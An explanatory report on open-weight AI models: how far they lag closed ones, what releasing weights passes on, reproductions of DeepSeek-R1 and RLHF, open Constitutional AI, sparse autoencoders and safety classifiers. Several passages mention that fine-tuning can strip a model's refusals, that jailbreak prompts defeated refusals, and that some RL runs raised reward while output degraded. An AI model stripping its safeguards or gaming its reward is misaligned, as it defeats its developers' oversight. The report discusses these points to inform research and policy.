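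*How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?*, from the UK's AI Security Institute (AISI), measures how far open-weight models lag behind closed ones in hacking ability. AISI gave models five attempts at each of 70 short tasks, such as finding a flaw in a program. GLM-5.2, an open-weight model from June 2026, did about as well as closed models released four months earlier. AISI also tested models on a simulated company network, where a complete attack takes 32 steps and would take a human expert about 20 hours. GLM-5.2 got as far on this test as a closed model released almost seven months earlier. The two results give the range of 4 to 7 months. AISI considers the network test weaker evidence because it has fewer such networks than short tasks.

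The US government's counterpart, the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), found larger gaps in general ability. CAISI (2026) put DeepSeek's V4 Pro about eight months behind the frontier. CAISI also rated GLM-5.2 level with a model released roughly six months earlier.

| Measured by | Open-weight models | Ability | Lag in months |
|---|---|---|---|
| Epoch AI | January 2023 to October 2025 | General | 3.5 |
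| Epoch AI | January to May 2026 | General | 4 (6 under the stricter rule) |
| CAISI | DeepSeek V4 Pro, April 2026 | General | About 8 |
| AISI | January to September 2025 | Hacking | 6 to 10 |
| AISI | DeepSeek V4 Pro and GLM-5.2, 2026 | Hacking | 4 to 7 |
| Epoch AI | GLM-5.3, October 2026 | Hacking | 6 to 7 |

The lag in general ability seems to have grown slightly, from 3.5 to 4 months, while AISI's estimate of the lag in hacking shrank, so there is no consistent trend. The increase is well within the uncertainty of the earlier estimate, and the method changed between the two.

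All of these figures may be too low. Open-weight developers appear to tune their models more heavily to well-known public tests, and *How far behind are open models* found that such tests understate the gap by almost a factor of two compared with private ones. Closed developers also sometimes hold back their best models. Outsiders cannot measure those models, so this secrecy can make the lag look shorter than it is.

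Even a perfect measurement of the lag would not isolate the effect of secrecy, because too much else changed at the same time. After 2022, many more companies began training large models, American export controls limited China's supply of chips, and distillation became easier as more strong models went on sale. The set of open-weight developers also changed. Meta, whose Llama 3.1 matched the best closed model for a while in 2024, has since moved towards closed releases. Meta needed 23 months to match GPT-3, whose design OpenAI had published, while DeepSeek needed about four months to match o1, whose method OpenAI had hidden, but this difference does not show that hiding a method helps followers.

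A fairer comparison would look at two kinds of model over the same years, one that developers had written about openly and one that they had not. Sara Hooker, then head of research at the AI company Cohere, suggested such a pair to Hemmadi in 2024. She said open models lagged further behind in handling images and text together than in text alone because companies had begun to share less by the time they developed the combined models. The pattern fits her explanation, but it could also have arisen because the combined models were newer or because suitable images were harder to collect. She gave no figures that would separate these causes.

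The timing of the gap suggests that hiding a new method delays rivals, but not by much. SemiAnalysis' *Are open models catching up* argues that the gap moves in cycles, in which a leading laboratory gets ahead with a new method and others then work out what it did and catch up. On this view, the average gap over a few months depends mostly on which part of a cycle those months cover. The lead from o1's new method lasted about four months, measured by release dates, and might have been shorter without OpenAI's secrecy. DeepMind's embargo lasts six months, so rivals may well have worked out a method, or replaced it with a better one, before the paper appears.

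A follower also needs time to train its model. Epoch AI points out that even a company that learned a new method on the day of its release might need three months for the training run, while the leader moved on. This makes computing, more than secrecy, the main source of the lead. Anthropic spent more than ten times as much on computing in 2025 as MiniMax and Z.ai combined, and Epoch AI doubts that copying, hiring and distillation together can close a gap that large. Secrecy did not keep Google ahead. In August 2026, more than a year after the Financial Times reported the new rules, Google's models were behind those of its American rivals in intelligence and coding tests, according to Fortune's *How stalled models, missed deadlines and staff burnout lead to the unraveling* (2026), and some open-weight Chinese models were outperforming them too.

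## What does releasing a model's weights pass on, and what does it withhold?

A developer can release a model's weights and still withhold much of how it made the model. DeepSeek released R1's weights and a report on the method, but not the training data or training code.

A model's weights are an ordinary computer file, so copying them takes little more than storage and a download, and every copy is exact. Anyone who downloads R1 gets the same numbers that DeepSeek has. Readers of a paper still have to build what it describes, just as the British laboratories that followed the Canadian laser had to make their own electrodes.

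A developer cannot take back weights it has released. A company that runs a model only on its own servers can correct it, close a customer's account or withdraw the model. Once the company has released the weights, it can remove its own download page or publish a corrected version, but other people keep their copies and decide whether to replace them.

### What a holder can and cannot do

Anyone with the weights and suitable hardware can run the model without an account or the developer's permission, and can keep the questions and answers private. They can also *fine-tune* the model, which means training it further on new examples. According to *DeepSeek-R1* (2025), DeepSeek distilled R1 by fine-tuning six open-weight models from Alibaba and Meta on about 800,000 examples it had prepared with R1, and so got six reasoning models without paying for their pretraining.

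Distillation is easier with weights too. The holder can generate as many answers as the hardware allows and gets the model's full reasoning text, whereas OpenAI hid o1's from customers. Researchers can also record the values inside the network while it processes a sentence, change some of them and see how the output changes. Customers who use a model through a paid interface usually get only the text it produces.

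Weights also let outsiders check a developer's claims. *Open R1* (2025), a project by Hugging Face, which hosts AI models and data sets, reran DeepSeek's tests on the six distilled models. On the AIME mathematics contest, its scores ranged from 7 points below DeepSeek's to about 2 points above. AIME has only 30 problems, so each is worth more than 3 points, and DeepSeek had said only that it averaged over between 4 and 64 answers per question. Hugging Face thought this probably explained the differences.

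Finding out what a model was trained on is much harder. Meta reported, as *OLMo* (2024) points out, that Llama 2's pretraining text included questions from MMLU, a widely used test of knowledge. A model can score well on a test because it has already seen the questions, and outsiders with only the weights would have found it hard to establish that the training text included them.

Someone who has a model's weights still needs a training recipe and a great deal of computing power to retrain the model from scratch, or to build a successor with a different design, size or pretraining text.

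### The cost of running a model

Running a model is much cheaper than developing one. In 2022, Cottier at Rethink Priorities estimated the computing cost of several uses of a GPT-3-like model. Most of the figures are for BLOOM, an open-weight model about the size of GPT-3. Cottier was 90% confident in each range.

| Use | Computing cost |
|---|---|
| 150 million English words in 24 hours, from one's own copy of BLOOM | $240 |
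| The same number of words from GPT-3, through OpenAI's paid service | $4,000 |
| As much text as 1% of all tweets, for a year | $160,000 ($88,000–$260,000) |
| Programming help for a million software developers | $2M ($260,000–$8.4M) |
| The largest viable deployment | $2.6M ($950,000–$6.2M) |

The last row is a rough estimate of the largest use that would make sense, based mainly on the two rows above it. That use would cost 20% as much as the computing needed to develop such a model, with a range of 10% to 68%. Most users need far less. Cottier thought a very good computer science graduate who had taken one relevant course would need about three months of preparation to run BLOOM for a day. He estimated that hundreds to thousands of people had the skills and money to run a GPT-3-like model themselves.

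The newest models are larger, so they need more memory. R1 has 671 billion weights. It uses only 37 billion for each token, but a fast system keeps them all in memory because the next token may need different ones. At one byte per weight, they take up 671 gigabytes, slightly more than the 640 gigabytes of a server with eight of Nvidia's 80-gigabyte H100 chips. Stanford HAI reports that the largest models of known size have stayed near a trillion weights for three years. An open-weight model of that size in 2026 would take up about 1,000 gigabytes and need two such servers. Storing each weight in half a byte would let it fit on one, but can make the model slightly less accurate.

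*Olmo 3* (Ettinger, Bertsch and colleagues, 2025) prices an H100 at $2 an hour. At that rate, one server costs $384 a day and two cost $768, excluding staff and the extra memory needed for the text the model is working on. Training costs far more. DeepSeek valued the chip time for V3, the model it made R1 from, at about $5.6 million.

Small models need much less hardware. A model with 32 billion weights fills 64 gigabytes at two bytes per weight and fits on one H100. The 7-billion-weight model distilled from R1 takes 14 gigabytes, which a good home computer can handle.

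Cottier's 20% is harder to apply to reasoning models. DeepSeek let R1 write up to 32,768 tokens per answer in its own tests, so a large service built on such a model may cost more, relative to the cost of developing the model, than one built on GPT-3 did.

### What DeepSeek left out

DeepSeek's report gave the formula for its training method, the rules for rewards and the order of the training stages. It omitted the values of two settings in that formula: the limit on how far one update can change the model, and the strength of a penalty for moving away from an earlier version of it. DeepSeek also did not release its training problems or the 800,000 examples.

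*DeepSeek-R1: does it conform to OSAID?*, a post on the Open Source Initiative's forum, argued that the release did not meet the Initiative's definition of open-source AI. The definition requires code that fully specifies how the developer processed the data and trained the model. DeepSeek had released its code under a permissive licence, but without this part, which the post called the "secret sauce".

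Hugging Face set out to build the missing pieces and had the first parts working by 2 February 2025, less than two weeks after R1's release. It divided the work into three steps:

1. Distil R1 into small models, as DeepSeek had done.
2. Repeat the reinforcement learning that DeepSeek had applied directly to a base model, a model that has had only pretraining.
3. Repeat the whole series of stages, from a base model to a finished reasoning model.

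Hugging Face completed the first step in May. It generated answers with R1, kept 350,000 that it had checked, and published them with the training recipe. Its model with 7 billion weights scored 52.7% on AIME, compared with the 51.3% that Hugging Face measured for DeepSeek's distilled model of the same size. On MATH-500, another mathematics test, it scored 89.0%, compared with 93.5% for DeepSeek's.

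The project's page has not marked the other two steps as complete. Hugging Face could use R1 itself to produce the training material for the first step, but for the other two it had to collect new problems and work out the settings. This is weak evidence that weights pass on a result more easily than a method. The team may also have had less reason to continue once other groups had published their own versions.

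### DAPO and the missing fixes

One of these groups, from the Chinese company ByteDance and Tsinghua University, measured how far the published method would take an outsider (Yu, Zhang and colleagues, 2025, *DAPO*). The group started with the same 32-billion-weight Alibaba model that DeepSeek had brought to 47% on AIME with reinforcement learning alone. It applied a plain version of DeepSeek's method, GRPO, and reached only 30%. It then added its own fixes one at a time.

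| Training method | AIME score |
|---|---|
| Plain GRPO | 30% |
| Leave out attempts that were cut off | 36% |
| Let rare tokens become likely faster | 38% |
| Penalise long attempts gradually | 41% |
| Give every token equal weight | 42% |
| Replace problems that teach nothing | 50% |
| DeepSeek's own result, for comparison | 47% |

Two of the fixes deal with length. The training program cuts off any attempt that passes a maximum number of tokens and by default penalizes it, even if the reasoning was sound up to that point. The group first left these attempts out of the update, which raised the score by six points. Later it added a penalty that rises linearly from zero at 16,384 tokens to a full point at 20,480. A right answer scores 1 and a wrong one −1, so a very long right answer still scores higher than a short wrong one.

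The model's attempts also soon became nearly identical, which left GRPO little to compare. GRPO limits how much one update can change a token's probability, usually to 20% of its current value in either direction. This hardly restrains a token with a probability of 90%, since a 20% increase would take it past 100%, but a token at 1% can rise only to 1.2%. An unusual but useful reasoning step therefore takes a long time to become common. The group raised the upper limit to 28% and kept the lower one at 20%, because loosening the lower limit would have let rare tokens disappear.

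GRPO also averages over the tokens in each attempt before combining the attempts. If one attempt has 100 tokens and another has 1,000, each token in the longer one counts a tenth as much. So the model learns too little from good long reasoning, and training barely discourages long stretches of repetition or nonsense. Giving every token equal weight added only one point, but Yu and colleagues found that it made training more stable.

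The last fix brought the largest gain. GRPO learns nothing from problems that the model always or never solves. As the model improves, it always solves more of the problems, so less of each batch is useful. The group made 16 attempts at each problem, discarded the problems whose answers were all right or all wrong, and drew new ones until it had a full batch of 512.

Each fix was tested on top of the earlier ones, so the last might have added fewer than eight points if it had come first. The group also rewrote its problems to have whole-number answers, which a program can check reliably. For example, a problem whose answer was 11 − 2√6 was changed to say that the answer has the form k − m√n and to ask for k + m + n, which is 19. DeepSeek trained on different problems, so some of the original 17-point gap may have come from the data rather than the method.

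Yu and colleagues suggested that DeepSeek might have omitted critical details, and noted that other groups had had similar trouble. Nobody outside DeepSeek can tell whether it used the same fixes, but it did leave out at least one relevant detail. GRPO's formula includes a penalty for drifting away from a reference model. Yu's group dropped this penalty because a model that learns to reason at length has to change a lot. DeepSeek dealt with the same problem by keeping the penalty but regularly replacing the reference model with the latest version of the model in training. The first version of *DeepSeek-R1* mentioned neither the problem nor this solution, which DeepSeek explained in a supplement it added later.

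The supplement also gives the number of problems of each type, including 26,000 in mathematics and 17,000 in competitive programming, and explains that DeepSeek left out mathematical proofs because their correctness is hard to check. Much of the missing training recipe was therefore easy enough to write down.

The gap did not last long either. The group published its result on 17 March 2025, eight weeks after R1's release, and needed half as many training steps as DeepSeek. It released its training code and 17,000 problems, so later groups did not have to work out the same fixes. Like the follower laboratories in the laser study, the group had to rediscover know-how that the source had not passed on, but it had the skill and computing power to do so quickly.

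### Fully open releases

A few developers publish everything. The Allen Institute for AI, a non-profit laboratory, did so for *Olmo 3*, a family of models with 7 billion and 32 billion weights. Stanford's Marin and the Swiss model Apertus are also fully open.

| Material | DeepSeek-R1 | Olmo 3 | What it lets outsiders do |
|---|---|---|---|
| Final weights | Yes | Yes | Run, fine-tune, distil and inspect the model |
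| Weights saved during training | No | Yes | See when an ability or a fault appeared |
| Pretraining text | No | Yes, about 6 trillion tokens | Search for test questions or private information |
| Post-training data | No, only a description | Yes | Repeat or change the later training |
| Code for preparing data and training | No | Yes | Train the model again |
| Code for the tests | No, only a description | Yes | Check the scores under the same conditions |
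| Training logs | No | Yes | Compare their own run with the original |

Retraining a model from the complete recipe is possible but expensive. Ettinger and colleagues trained the 32-billion-weight reasoning model in about 56 days on 1,024 H100 chips, which would cost $2.75 million at $2 per chip-hour. This cost covers training with the finished recipe, including restarts after crashes, but little of the research behind it. They also released a sample of 150 billion tokens, about a fortieth of the pretraining text, for groups that can afford only small experiments.

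Open data also makes some research results easier to trust. Ettinger and colleagues warn that if hidden pretraining text contains the test questions, training with meaningless rewards can raise a model's score as much as training with correct ones, because the model may be getting better at producing answers it has already seen. Alibaba has not published the pretraining text of the model used in the DAPO experiments, so outsiders cannot rule this out. It would affect the scores of 30%, 47% and 50% more than the comparison between them, because all three started from the same model. For Olmo 3, the developers could search the earlier training data and remove overlapping problems before they began reinforcement learning.

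Fully open models can compete with open-weight models of the same size. An improved version, Olmo 3.1 Think, scored 80.6% on the 2024 AIME problems, against 80.8% for Alibaba's Qwen 3 with 32 billion weights, although Alibaba had trained its model on about six times as much text. On the science questions of GPQA, Qwen 3 led 67.3% to 57.5%. The gap to the largest models is wider. On the 2025 AIME problems, Olmo scored 78.1%, while the other models in Stanford HAI's comparison scored between 91.3% and 95.7%. Some of those models are far larger, so the gap is weak evidence about the effect of openness.

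### The dispute over safety

Supporters of open weights argue that outsiders can examine a model much more thoroughly when they have its weights. Outsiders can then look for faults without the developer's approval and publish results the company might prefer to keep quiet. They can also repeat a test years later on exactly the same model, even if the company has since changed or withdrawn it. Fully open releases also let researchers trace parts of a model's reasoning back to its training text.

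Open weights also give powerful models to people who could not build one themselves. Rethink Priorities was 85% confident that no university, very small company or independent group had developed a model comparable to GPT-3 by itself in the two years after GPT-3 appeared. Many of these groups could have run one. Opponents of open weights see a risk in this, because most people lack the computing power and expertise to build a dangerous model but could still use one. Cottier concluded that efforts to limit the spread of such models should focus on development, where those obstacles are greatest.

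The second objection concerns safeguards. A company that runs its own model can filter questions and answers, watch for suspicious use and ban accounts. None of these safeguards come with the weights. The model's tendency to refuse some requests does, but it comes from training, and more training can weaken it. Late stages of training can change which questions a model answers. DeepSeek's R1, for example, scored 63.7% on a test of factual questions in Chinese, and DeepSeek said it would have scored over 70% without safety training, which made it refuse some of the questions. Someone who has a model's weights and wants fewer refusals can fine-tune it on examples of answers to the kinds of requests it refuses, at a small fraction of the cost of pretraining.

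Supporters reply that a determined person can also trick a closed model into answering, and that withholding one model achieves little if another developer releases a similar one. Open-weight models have recently trailed the best closed ones by only several months. Opponents answer that those months may be enough time to find and fix some of the weaknesses a new model could exploit.

As a compromise, Meta let researchers download the weights of OPT-175B only after approving their requests. This reduces the number of copies, but each approved researcher still has a complete copy, and Meta cannot check what happens to it. With *structured access*, the developer keeps the weights and lets outsiders use or study the model under set conditions. The developer can then correct mistakes, but outsiders still need its permission and may not be able to examine everything they want to.

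The case for release is strongest when people can already download a similar model, because another one adds little to what they can do. It is weakest for the first open-weight model with a new and dangerous ability. Tests before release may miss that ability, and the developer could not withdraw the model if someone discovered the ability later.

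## Do safety techniques spread through publication?

OpenAI gave no details of how it trained GPT-4, but a year earlier it had published the method it used to make its models follow instructions. Other developers widely adopted that method. A published safety technique spreads only if other developers can make it work and want to use it.

### Training from human feedback

One common form of post-training is reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), in which people's judgements of a model's answers supply the reward. At OpenAI, Stiennon, Ouyang and colleagues (2020), in *Learning to summarize from human feedback*, used it to train models that summarised Reddit posts. Ouyang, Wu and colleagues (2022), in *Training language models to follow instructions with human feedback*, then applied it to GPT-3 and called the result InstructGPT. They worked in three steps:

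1. About 40 contractors wrote good answers to prompts, and OpenAI fine-tuned GPT-3 on roughly 13,000 prompts with such answers.
2. For about 33,000 prompts, the contractors ranked between four and nine of the model's answers. A ranking of nine answers gives 36 pairs. From these pairs a second model, the *reward model*, learned to give every answer a score.
3. The first model answered about 31,000 prompts, the reward model scored the answers, and an algorithm called PPO made high-scoring answers more likely.

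The reward model's scores predict which answer a person will prefer. If answer A scores *a* and answer B scores *b*, the predicted probability that the person prefers A is 1 ÷ (1 + e^(b − a)). Equal scores give 50%, a lead of one point gives 73%, and two points give 88%. Training adjusts the scores so that these predictions fit the contractors' choices. In step 3, the program also subtracts a penalty if the model moves far from its state after step 1. Without the penalty, the model can drift towards strange text that the reward model scores highly.

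Contractors preferred InstructGPT's answers to those from GPT-3 in 85% of comparisons. On tasks such as summarising a given text, InstructGPT made up information in 21% of its answers, compared with 41% for GPT-3. By the time outsiders had reproduced the earlier summarisation results, OpenAI, Anthropic and Google had all already used RLHF on their large models.

### Reproducing the summarisation results

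Outsiders reproduced those results openly in March 2024, three and a half years after OpenAI's paper. Huang, Noukhovitch and colleagues (2024), in *The N+ Implementation Details of RLHF with PPO*, chose the summarisation work over InstructGPT because it is easier to judge a short summary than, say, hundreds of lines of code. They could use OpenAI's code, its human comparisons and one of its trained models. They still ended up with a list of 25 details that a follower should know, including these:

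- **The end marker.** Every sample summary ends with a special marker to show that the text is over. Training programs also pad short examples to a common length, and programmers often use the same marker as padding. The program ignores padding when it trains the model, so it then ignores the real end markers too, and the model often fails to learn when to stop.
- **Summaries that never end.** The reward model learned to score a summary only at its end marker, so a summary without one has no valid score. Huang and colleagues suspect that OpenAI gave these summaries a fixed score of −1, as an earlier project had done.
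- **Dropout.** Many training programs randomly switch off parts of the network during training, which is called dropout. PPO compares the probability of each token before and after an update. With dropout on, the two numbers differ even when the weights have not changed, so the comparison is unreliable.
- **Reused posts.** OpenAI's model practised on a million summaries, but the data set has only 116,722 posts. Huang and colleagues guessed that OpenAI had shuffled the posts and gone through them between eight and nine times.

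OpenAI's code also settled a question about a formula for the reward model's starting weights, which Huang and colleagues believed was slightly misprinted in the paper. Someone with only the paper would have had to notice the problem and then guess the correction.

The reproduction worked for the larger models. Those with 2.8 billion and 6.9 billion weights did better than the 1.3-billion-weight model OpenAI had released. Another language model, used as a judge, rated the best 6.9-billion-weight model's summaries above human-written ones nearly 80% of the time. Larger models also did better than smaller ones, as OpenAI had found.

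Two runs with the smallest model, which had a billion weights, failed even though their total reward rose, so a team that watched only the reward would have thought they had succeeded. Their measured drift from the starting model reached about 50 and 85. At the published penalty of 0.05 per unit, this subtracted 2.5 and 4.25 points from their reward, but their scores from the reward model rose by more. The outside judge preferred their summaries to human ones less than 20% of the time, and the model had started running words together without spaces.

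Many developers now skip the third step. *Direct preference optimization* (DPO) trains the model directly on the ranked pairs, making the preferred answer more likely relative to the rejected one. It needs no separate reward model, whereas PPO usually keeps three or four models in memory. Huang and colleagues name the open models Zephyr, Tulu and Mixtral as examples of its use. In their tests, DPO predicted human preferences less accurately than a reward model at all three model sizes. So part of what spread from OpenAI's work was a substitute that needs less memory but may not be quite as good.

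### Open versions of Constitutional AI

Anthropic's *Constitutional AI* (2022) replaced people's judgements about harm with a model's. The developer writes a short list of principles, the constitution. The model answers a harmful question, uses one of the principles to criticise its answer, and then revises the answer. The developer fine-tunes the model on the revised answers. The model then writes pairs of answers, an AI model picks the less harmful answer in each pair, and these choices supply the reward for further training.

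Anthropic also published its principles and a large set of harmful questions, which made the method fairly easy to try. Hugging Face's *Constitutional AI with Open LLMs* (2024) applied it to a model with 7 billion weights from the French company Mistral. The model tended to begin revised answers with phrases such as "sure, here is a revised response", which would have ended up in the training data. Hugging Face needed worked examples of criticism and revision to prevent this, and it wrote new ones because Anthropic's did not suit such a different model.

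Hugging Face's model with constitutional training avoided a harmful answer on all ten test questions, compared with five for a model without that training. When testers added a prompt meant to get round refusals, the scores fell to five with the training and one without it. Ten questions are too few for precise conclusions, but a gap of that size is unlikely to be pure chance. Hugging Face found no clear loss of helpfulness.

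Moodley and Kapros (2025) followed the same recipe for a course project, *Training a Constitutional AI model using Hugging Face*, working four or five hours a week for a month.

Others got worse results. Zhang (2025), in *Constitution or Collapse?*, trained the 8-billion-weight version of Meta's Llama 3. Attacks then drew a harmful answer 42% of the time, down from 71%, but the model's helpfulness score fell by 9.8%, and it sometimes ended an answer by repeating the same polite sentences. Zhang traced the repetition to repeated emojis in the revised answers used for training, and suggested that small models may be too weak to improve themselves. Hugging Face's model was no larger, so uncleaned training data seems at least as likely a cause. Menke and Tan, in *How Effective Is Constitutional AI in Small LLMs?*, found that self-criticism clearly reduced harm in small models based on Llama but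 worked less well in other small models.

Anthropic and OpenAI have since moved on to *character training*, which aims for traits such as curiosity and open-mindedness as well as harmless answers. Neither has disclosed its full method. The first open version came in November 2025, more than a year after Anthropic outlined its approach. In *Open Character Training*, Maiya, Bartsch and colleagues (2025) wrote roughly ten first-person statements for each character, such as a humorous or a caring one. A stronger model answered questions in that character, and the researchers used DPO to train a smaller model to prefer those answers to its own. The smaller model then wrote 12,000 texts in character, including descriptions of itself and conversations with itself, and they trained it further on these texts.

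The method had a consistent effect on three open-weight models. Maiya and colleagues ranked about 150 traits by how much each model preferred to express them. The correlation between the models' rankings averaged 0.44 before training and 0.87 afterwards. Outsiders therefore have a working method, though they cannot tell how closely it resembles the ones Anthropic and OpenAI use.

### Sparse autoencoders

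Interpretability researchers try to work out what a model is doing from the values inside its network. Individual values are hard to interpret because the model seems to represent each idea as a combination of many values. A *sparse autoencoder* is a small network that learns a dictionary of such combinations, called features, and rebuilds the model's values from as few of them as it can.

Suppose part of a model produces only two values, 3 and 4, instead of the thousands a real one produces. An autoencoder's dictionary contains the features (1, 0), (0, 1) and (0.6, 0.8). The autoencoder can rebuild the values as 3 × (1, 0) + 4 × (0, 1), or as 5 × (0.6, 0.8). Both are exact, but the second uses one feature instead of two. Training minimises the squared error plus a fixed penalty for each feature in use, so it favours the second. Researchers look at which texts make the feature (0.6, 0.8)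 active. If those texts are all legal contracts, the feature probably relates to contracts, and researchers can test this by changing its strength and watching the model's output.

In 2023, two groups, one of them at Anthropic, published the first papers on using sparse autoencoders for language models, and both studied small models. Anthropic and OpenAI applied the method to their own large models the following year. Other researchers could read about this work but could not easily build on it, because the models were closed and most could not afford to train a full set of autoencoders for an open model.

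Google DeepMind has released two sets of sparse autoencoders for free. For *Gemma Scope*, Lieberum, Rajamanoharan and colleagues (2024) trained more than 400 of them, with over 30 million features in total, on Google's open-weight Gemma 2 models. They used more than 20% of the computing used to train GPT-3 and stored about 20 petabytes of recorded values. Gemma Scope 2 (Google DeepMind, 2025) covers every size of Gemma 3, up to 27 billion weights, and required about 110 petabytes of storage. Anyone can download both sets or browse the features on the website Neuronpedia without writing code.

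Researchers elsewhere have used these sets, partly to question how useful they are. *Transformer Key-Value Memories Are Nearly as Interpretable as Sparse Autoencoders* (2025) loaded autoencoders for Gemma 2 and Llama through an open software library and found little advantage over parts of the network that researchers can read without extra training. *Comparing Sparsified MLPs and Transcoders* (2026) used Gemma Scope 2 and public sets for Llama and Qwen models. It argued that many features of transcoders, related tools that predict a layer's output from its input, are single units of the original network "in disguise". Google DeepMind's own team has also given basic research on such tools a lower priority, according to *Announcing Gemma Scope 2*. The release thus spread the technique and let outsiders test whether it was worth the effort.

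Outsiders cannot do any of this on a closed model, so they cannot check what Anthropic and OpenAI have reported about the features inside their own models. They also cannot tell whether a warning sign found in Gemma exists in a larger closed model.

### Safeguards and evaluation tools

A *safety classifier* is a separate model that reads a question to the main model, or its answer, and estimates how likely the text is to be dangerous. Meta has released the weights of its Llama Guard classifiers since 2023, so other companies can run them. Anthropic described its Constitutional Classifiers in early 2025 but did not release them. Anthropic reported that the classifiers cut the success rate of a set of attacks from 86% to 4.4% and increased the computation needed to run the model by about 24%.

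A company that wants to run a classifier also has to choose a threshold, the score above which it blocks or reviews a request. Take an invented service with a million requests a day, of which 100 are dangerous:

| Threshold | Dangerous requests caught | Harmless requests flagged | Share of flagged requests that are dangerous | Staff time at two minutes each |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Low | 95 | 5,000 | 2% | 170 hours a day |
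| High | 80 | 500 | 14% | 19 hours a day |

The same classifier could produce the results in either row. Which one is better depends on how bad the missed requests are, how many annoyed customers the company will accept and how many reviewers it can pay. Companies rarely publish these choices, so a follower learns that a classifier can work but not how to run one at a reasonable cost.

Evaluation tools are easier to pass on because developers do not have to build them into a product. The UK's AISI released its testing software, Inspect, in 2024, and Anthropic released an auditing tool called Petri in October 2025. In Petri, one model plays the user in many invented situations, and another reads the conversations and scores the tested model for behaviour such as deception. Outsiders can also use Petri on closed models if they can pay for access.

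*Real-World Gaps in AI Governance Research* (Strauss, Moure and colleagues, 2025) argues that public tests have limits. They cover only the failures that researchers already know how to measure, and the next model has probably seen the questions in training. Companies have better evidence in their records of real conversations, incident reports and internal test results, but they usually keep these private.

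| Technique | Often public | Usually private |
|---|---|---|
| Feedback training | Steps, formulas, some code and human comparisons | Customers' prompts, the current training recipe |
| Sparse autoencoders | Method, code, trained sets for open-weight models | Trained sets for closed models |
| Safety classifiers | Method, main results, sometimes weights | Training data, thresholds, staffing, most running costs |
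| Evaluation tools | Code, sample situations, scores | Internal tests, incident reports, records of real use |

### Why a published technique may go unused

Feedback training spread under unusually good conditions. It took little extra computing for a company that already had a large model. The main training run for the largest InstructGPT took 60 petaflop/s-days, a unit of computing work, which is less than 2% of the 3,640 used to train GPT-3. Feedback training also made the product better, so customers had a reason to want it.

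InstructGPT at first did worse than GPT-3 on some public tests of reading and translation, a loss Ouyang and colleagues called an *alignment tax*. They removed most of it by mixing some ordinary pretraining text into the last stage of training, and warned that a technique with a high tax "might not see adoption". Zhang's model paid a similar tax when it lost 9.8% in helpfulness.

Interpretability offers customers much less. Gemma Scope took at least twelve times as much compute as that InstructGPT run, and it did not make Gemma better at answering questions. A safety classifier adds to the cost of every request, and most customers would notice it only when it blocked something harmless. A company may still want one to avoid scandals or lawsuits, but that benefit is harder to measure than customers' preference for better answers.

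Some techniques also depend on data that only the original developer has. OpenAI took most of its InstructGPT prompts from customers who were trying out earlier versions. Ouyang and colleagues compared InstructGPT with GPT-3 models fine-tuned on two large public collections of tasks, using about a million examples from each. Contractors preferred InstructGPT to one of these models 78% of the time and to the other 79% of the time. The public collections consisted largely of tasks that a computer can mark, such as classification, while customers mostly wanted help with writing and ideas. The comparison was biased towards InstructGPT because the test prompts also came from OpenAI's customers, but a company copying the technique to sell a similar product has to satisfy similar requests. It can start as OpenAI did, by paying people to write prompts.

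Nobody knows how widely developers have adopted most safeguards. Papers show which companies have studied a technique, but rarely whether they use it before every release. Companies that build products on someone else's model are even harder to observe. Strauss and colleagues note that many of the protections in an app such as ChatGPT may be missing when another company uses the same model through a paid interface. They found little or no published research on how many of these companies add their own protections, or how well.

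### Does safety work also make models more capable?

The qualities that helped feedback training spread also led to the objection that publishing it may have sped up AI development in general. Contractors preferred answers from a version of InstructGPT with 1.3 billion weights to answers from GPT-3, which has 175 billion. Ouyang and colleagues concluded that feedback training improved helpfulness more than making the model a hundred times larger did. OpenAI used a similar method for ChatGPT, whose success drew many more companies and much more money into the field.

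A model that follows instructions better is also more useful to people with bad intentions, as Ouyang and colleagues acknowledged. When they told InstructGPT to be as biased as possible, it wrote more toxic text than a GPT-3 model of the same size. The training methods have other uses too. DeepSeek trained R1 to reason using GRPO, a variant of PPO.

Feedback training may mostly give users easier access to abilities the model already has. When testers gave GPT-3 a few well-chosen examples before each request, the share of comparisons that InstructGPT won fell from 85% to 71%. InstructGPT also did no better than GPT-3 on several public tests of ability. But a company earns money from what its customers can get a model to do, so easier access would still have largely the same effect on competition.

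Defenders also say safety researchers needed the method. Ouyang and colleagues described it as a building block for several plans to control much stronger systems, and thought that using it in a real product would reveal problems that researchers had not found through theory. Paul Christiano, who worked on both OpenAI papers, has argued that companies would soon have found something similar. He thinks a delay would have left people underestimating their models for longer and made later progress more abrupt.

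Nobody can test what would have happened without the papers on feedback training. OpenAI could have built ChatGPT without publishing anything, so the only harm publication could have done was to help its rivals, some of which already had researchers with relevant experience. The objection that published safety work helps competitors build better models is stronger for feedback training than for most safety techniques. A classifier that blocks dangerous requests, for example, would help them little.

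### How concentrated is safety research?

A few companies produce much of the safety research that others cite. Strauss and colleagues collected generative AI papers that five companies (Anthropic, Google DeepMind, Meta, Microsoft and OpenAI) and six American universities published from January 2020 to March 2025, and identified 1,178 on safety and reliability. Anthropic, OpenAI and Google DeepMind each received far more citations for this work than any of the universities.

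The universities published more safety papers, however, with 795 to the companies' 383. After adjusting for shared authorship, Google DeepMind was the only company that published more than any single university. The table covers all generative AI papers, not just those on safety, and divides credit for each paper among its authors' institutions.

| | Papers | Citations | Citations per paper |
|---|---|---|---|
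| Six universities | 3,578 | 78,858 | 22 |
| Five companies | 1,527 | 119,845 | 78 |

The companies' share of citations is probably even larger, because the data omit the InstructGPT paper, whose roughly 13,000 citations would raise OpenAI's total by almost three-quarters. But the sample also leaves out every university outside the United States and most other companies. A language model sorted the papers into categories, and citations measure attention rather than quality.

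The companies' papers mostly cover training and testing before release. Only 4% of their generative AI papers, and 6% of the universities', deal with areas such as persuasion, misinformation, medicine or finance, where Strauss and colleagues see high risks once people use the models. Just four papers in the collection address moderation and filtering, although companies use both widely. Strauss and colleagues think companies have little incentive to publish evidence that could hurt sales or be used against them in court.

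High citation counts show that outsiders read and use what these companies publish, which also makes the rest of the field dependent on a few publishers. Strauss and colleagues found some evidence that publications fell overall between 2023 and 2024, most steeply at Google DeepMind.

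## When does publication help attackers more than defenders?

A published result can help both people who want to misuse a technology and people who want to prevent misuse. In *The Offense-Defense Balance of Scientific Knowledge*, Shevlane and Dafoe (2020) proposed a way to judge which group gains more. They wrote after the argument over GPT-2, in which OpenAI and its critics both borrowed ideas from computer security. Shevlane and Dafoe thought those ideas often did not suit AI.

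### What each side gains

Attackers gain little from a publication if they cannot use it, or if they would have learned the same things anyway through their own research or from one another. Some never read scientific papers, and others lack the money, equipment or skills to apply them. Work meant for defenders can also help attackers, since someone who knows how a detector works can look for ways around it.

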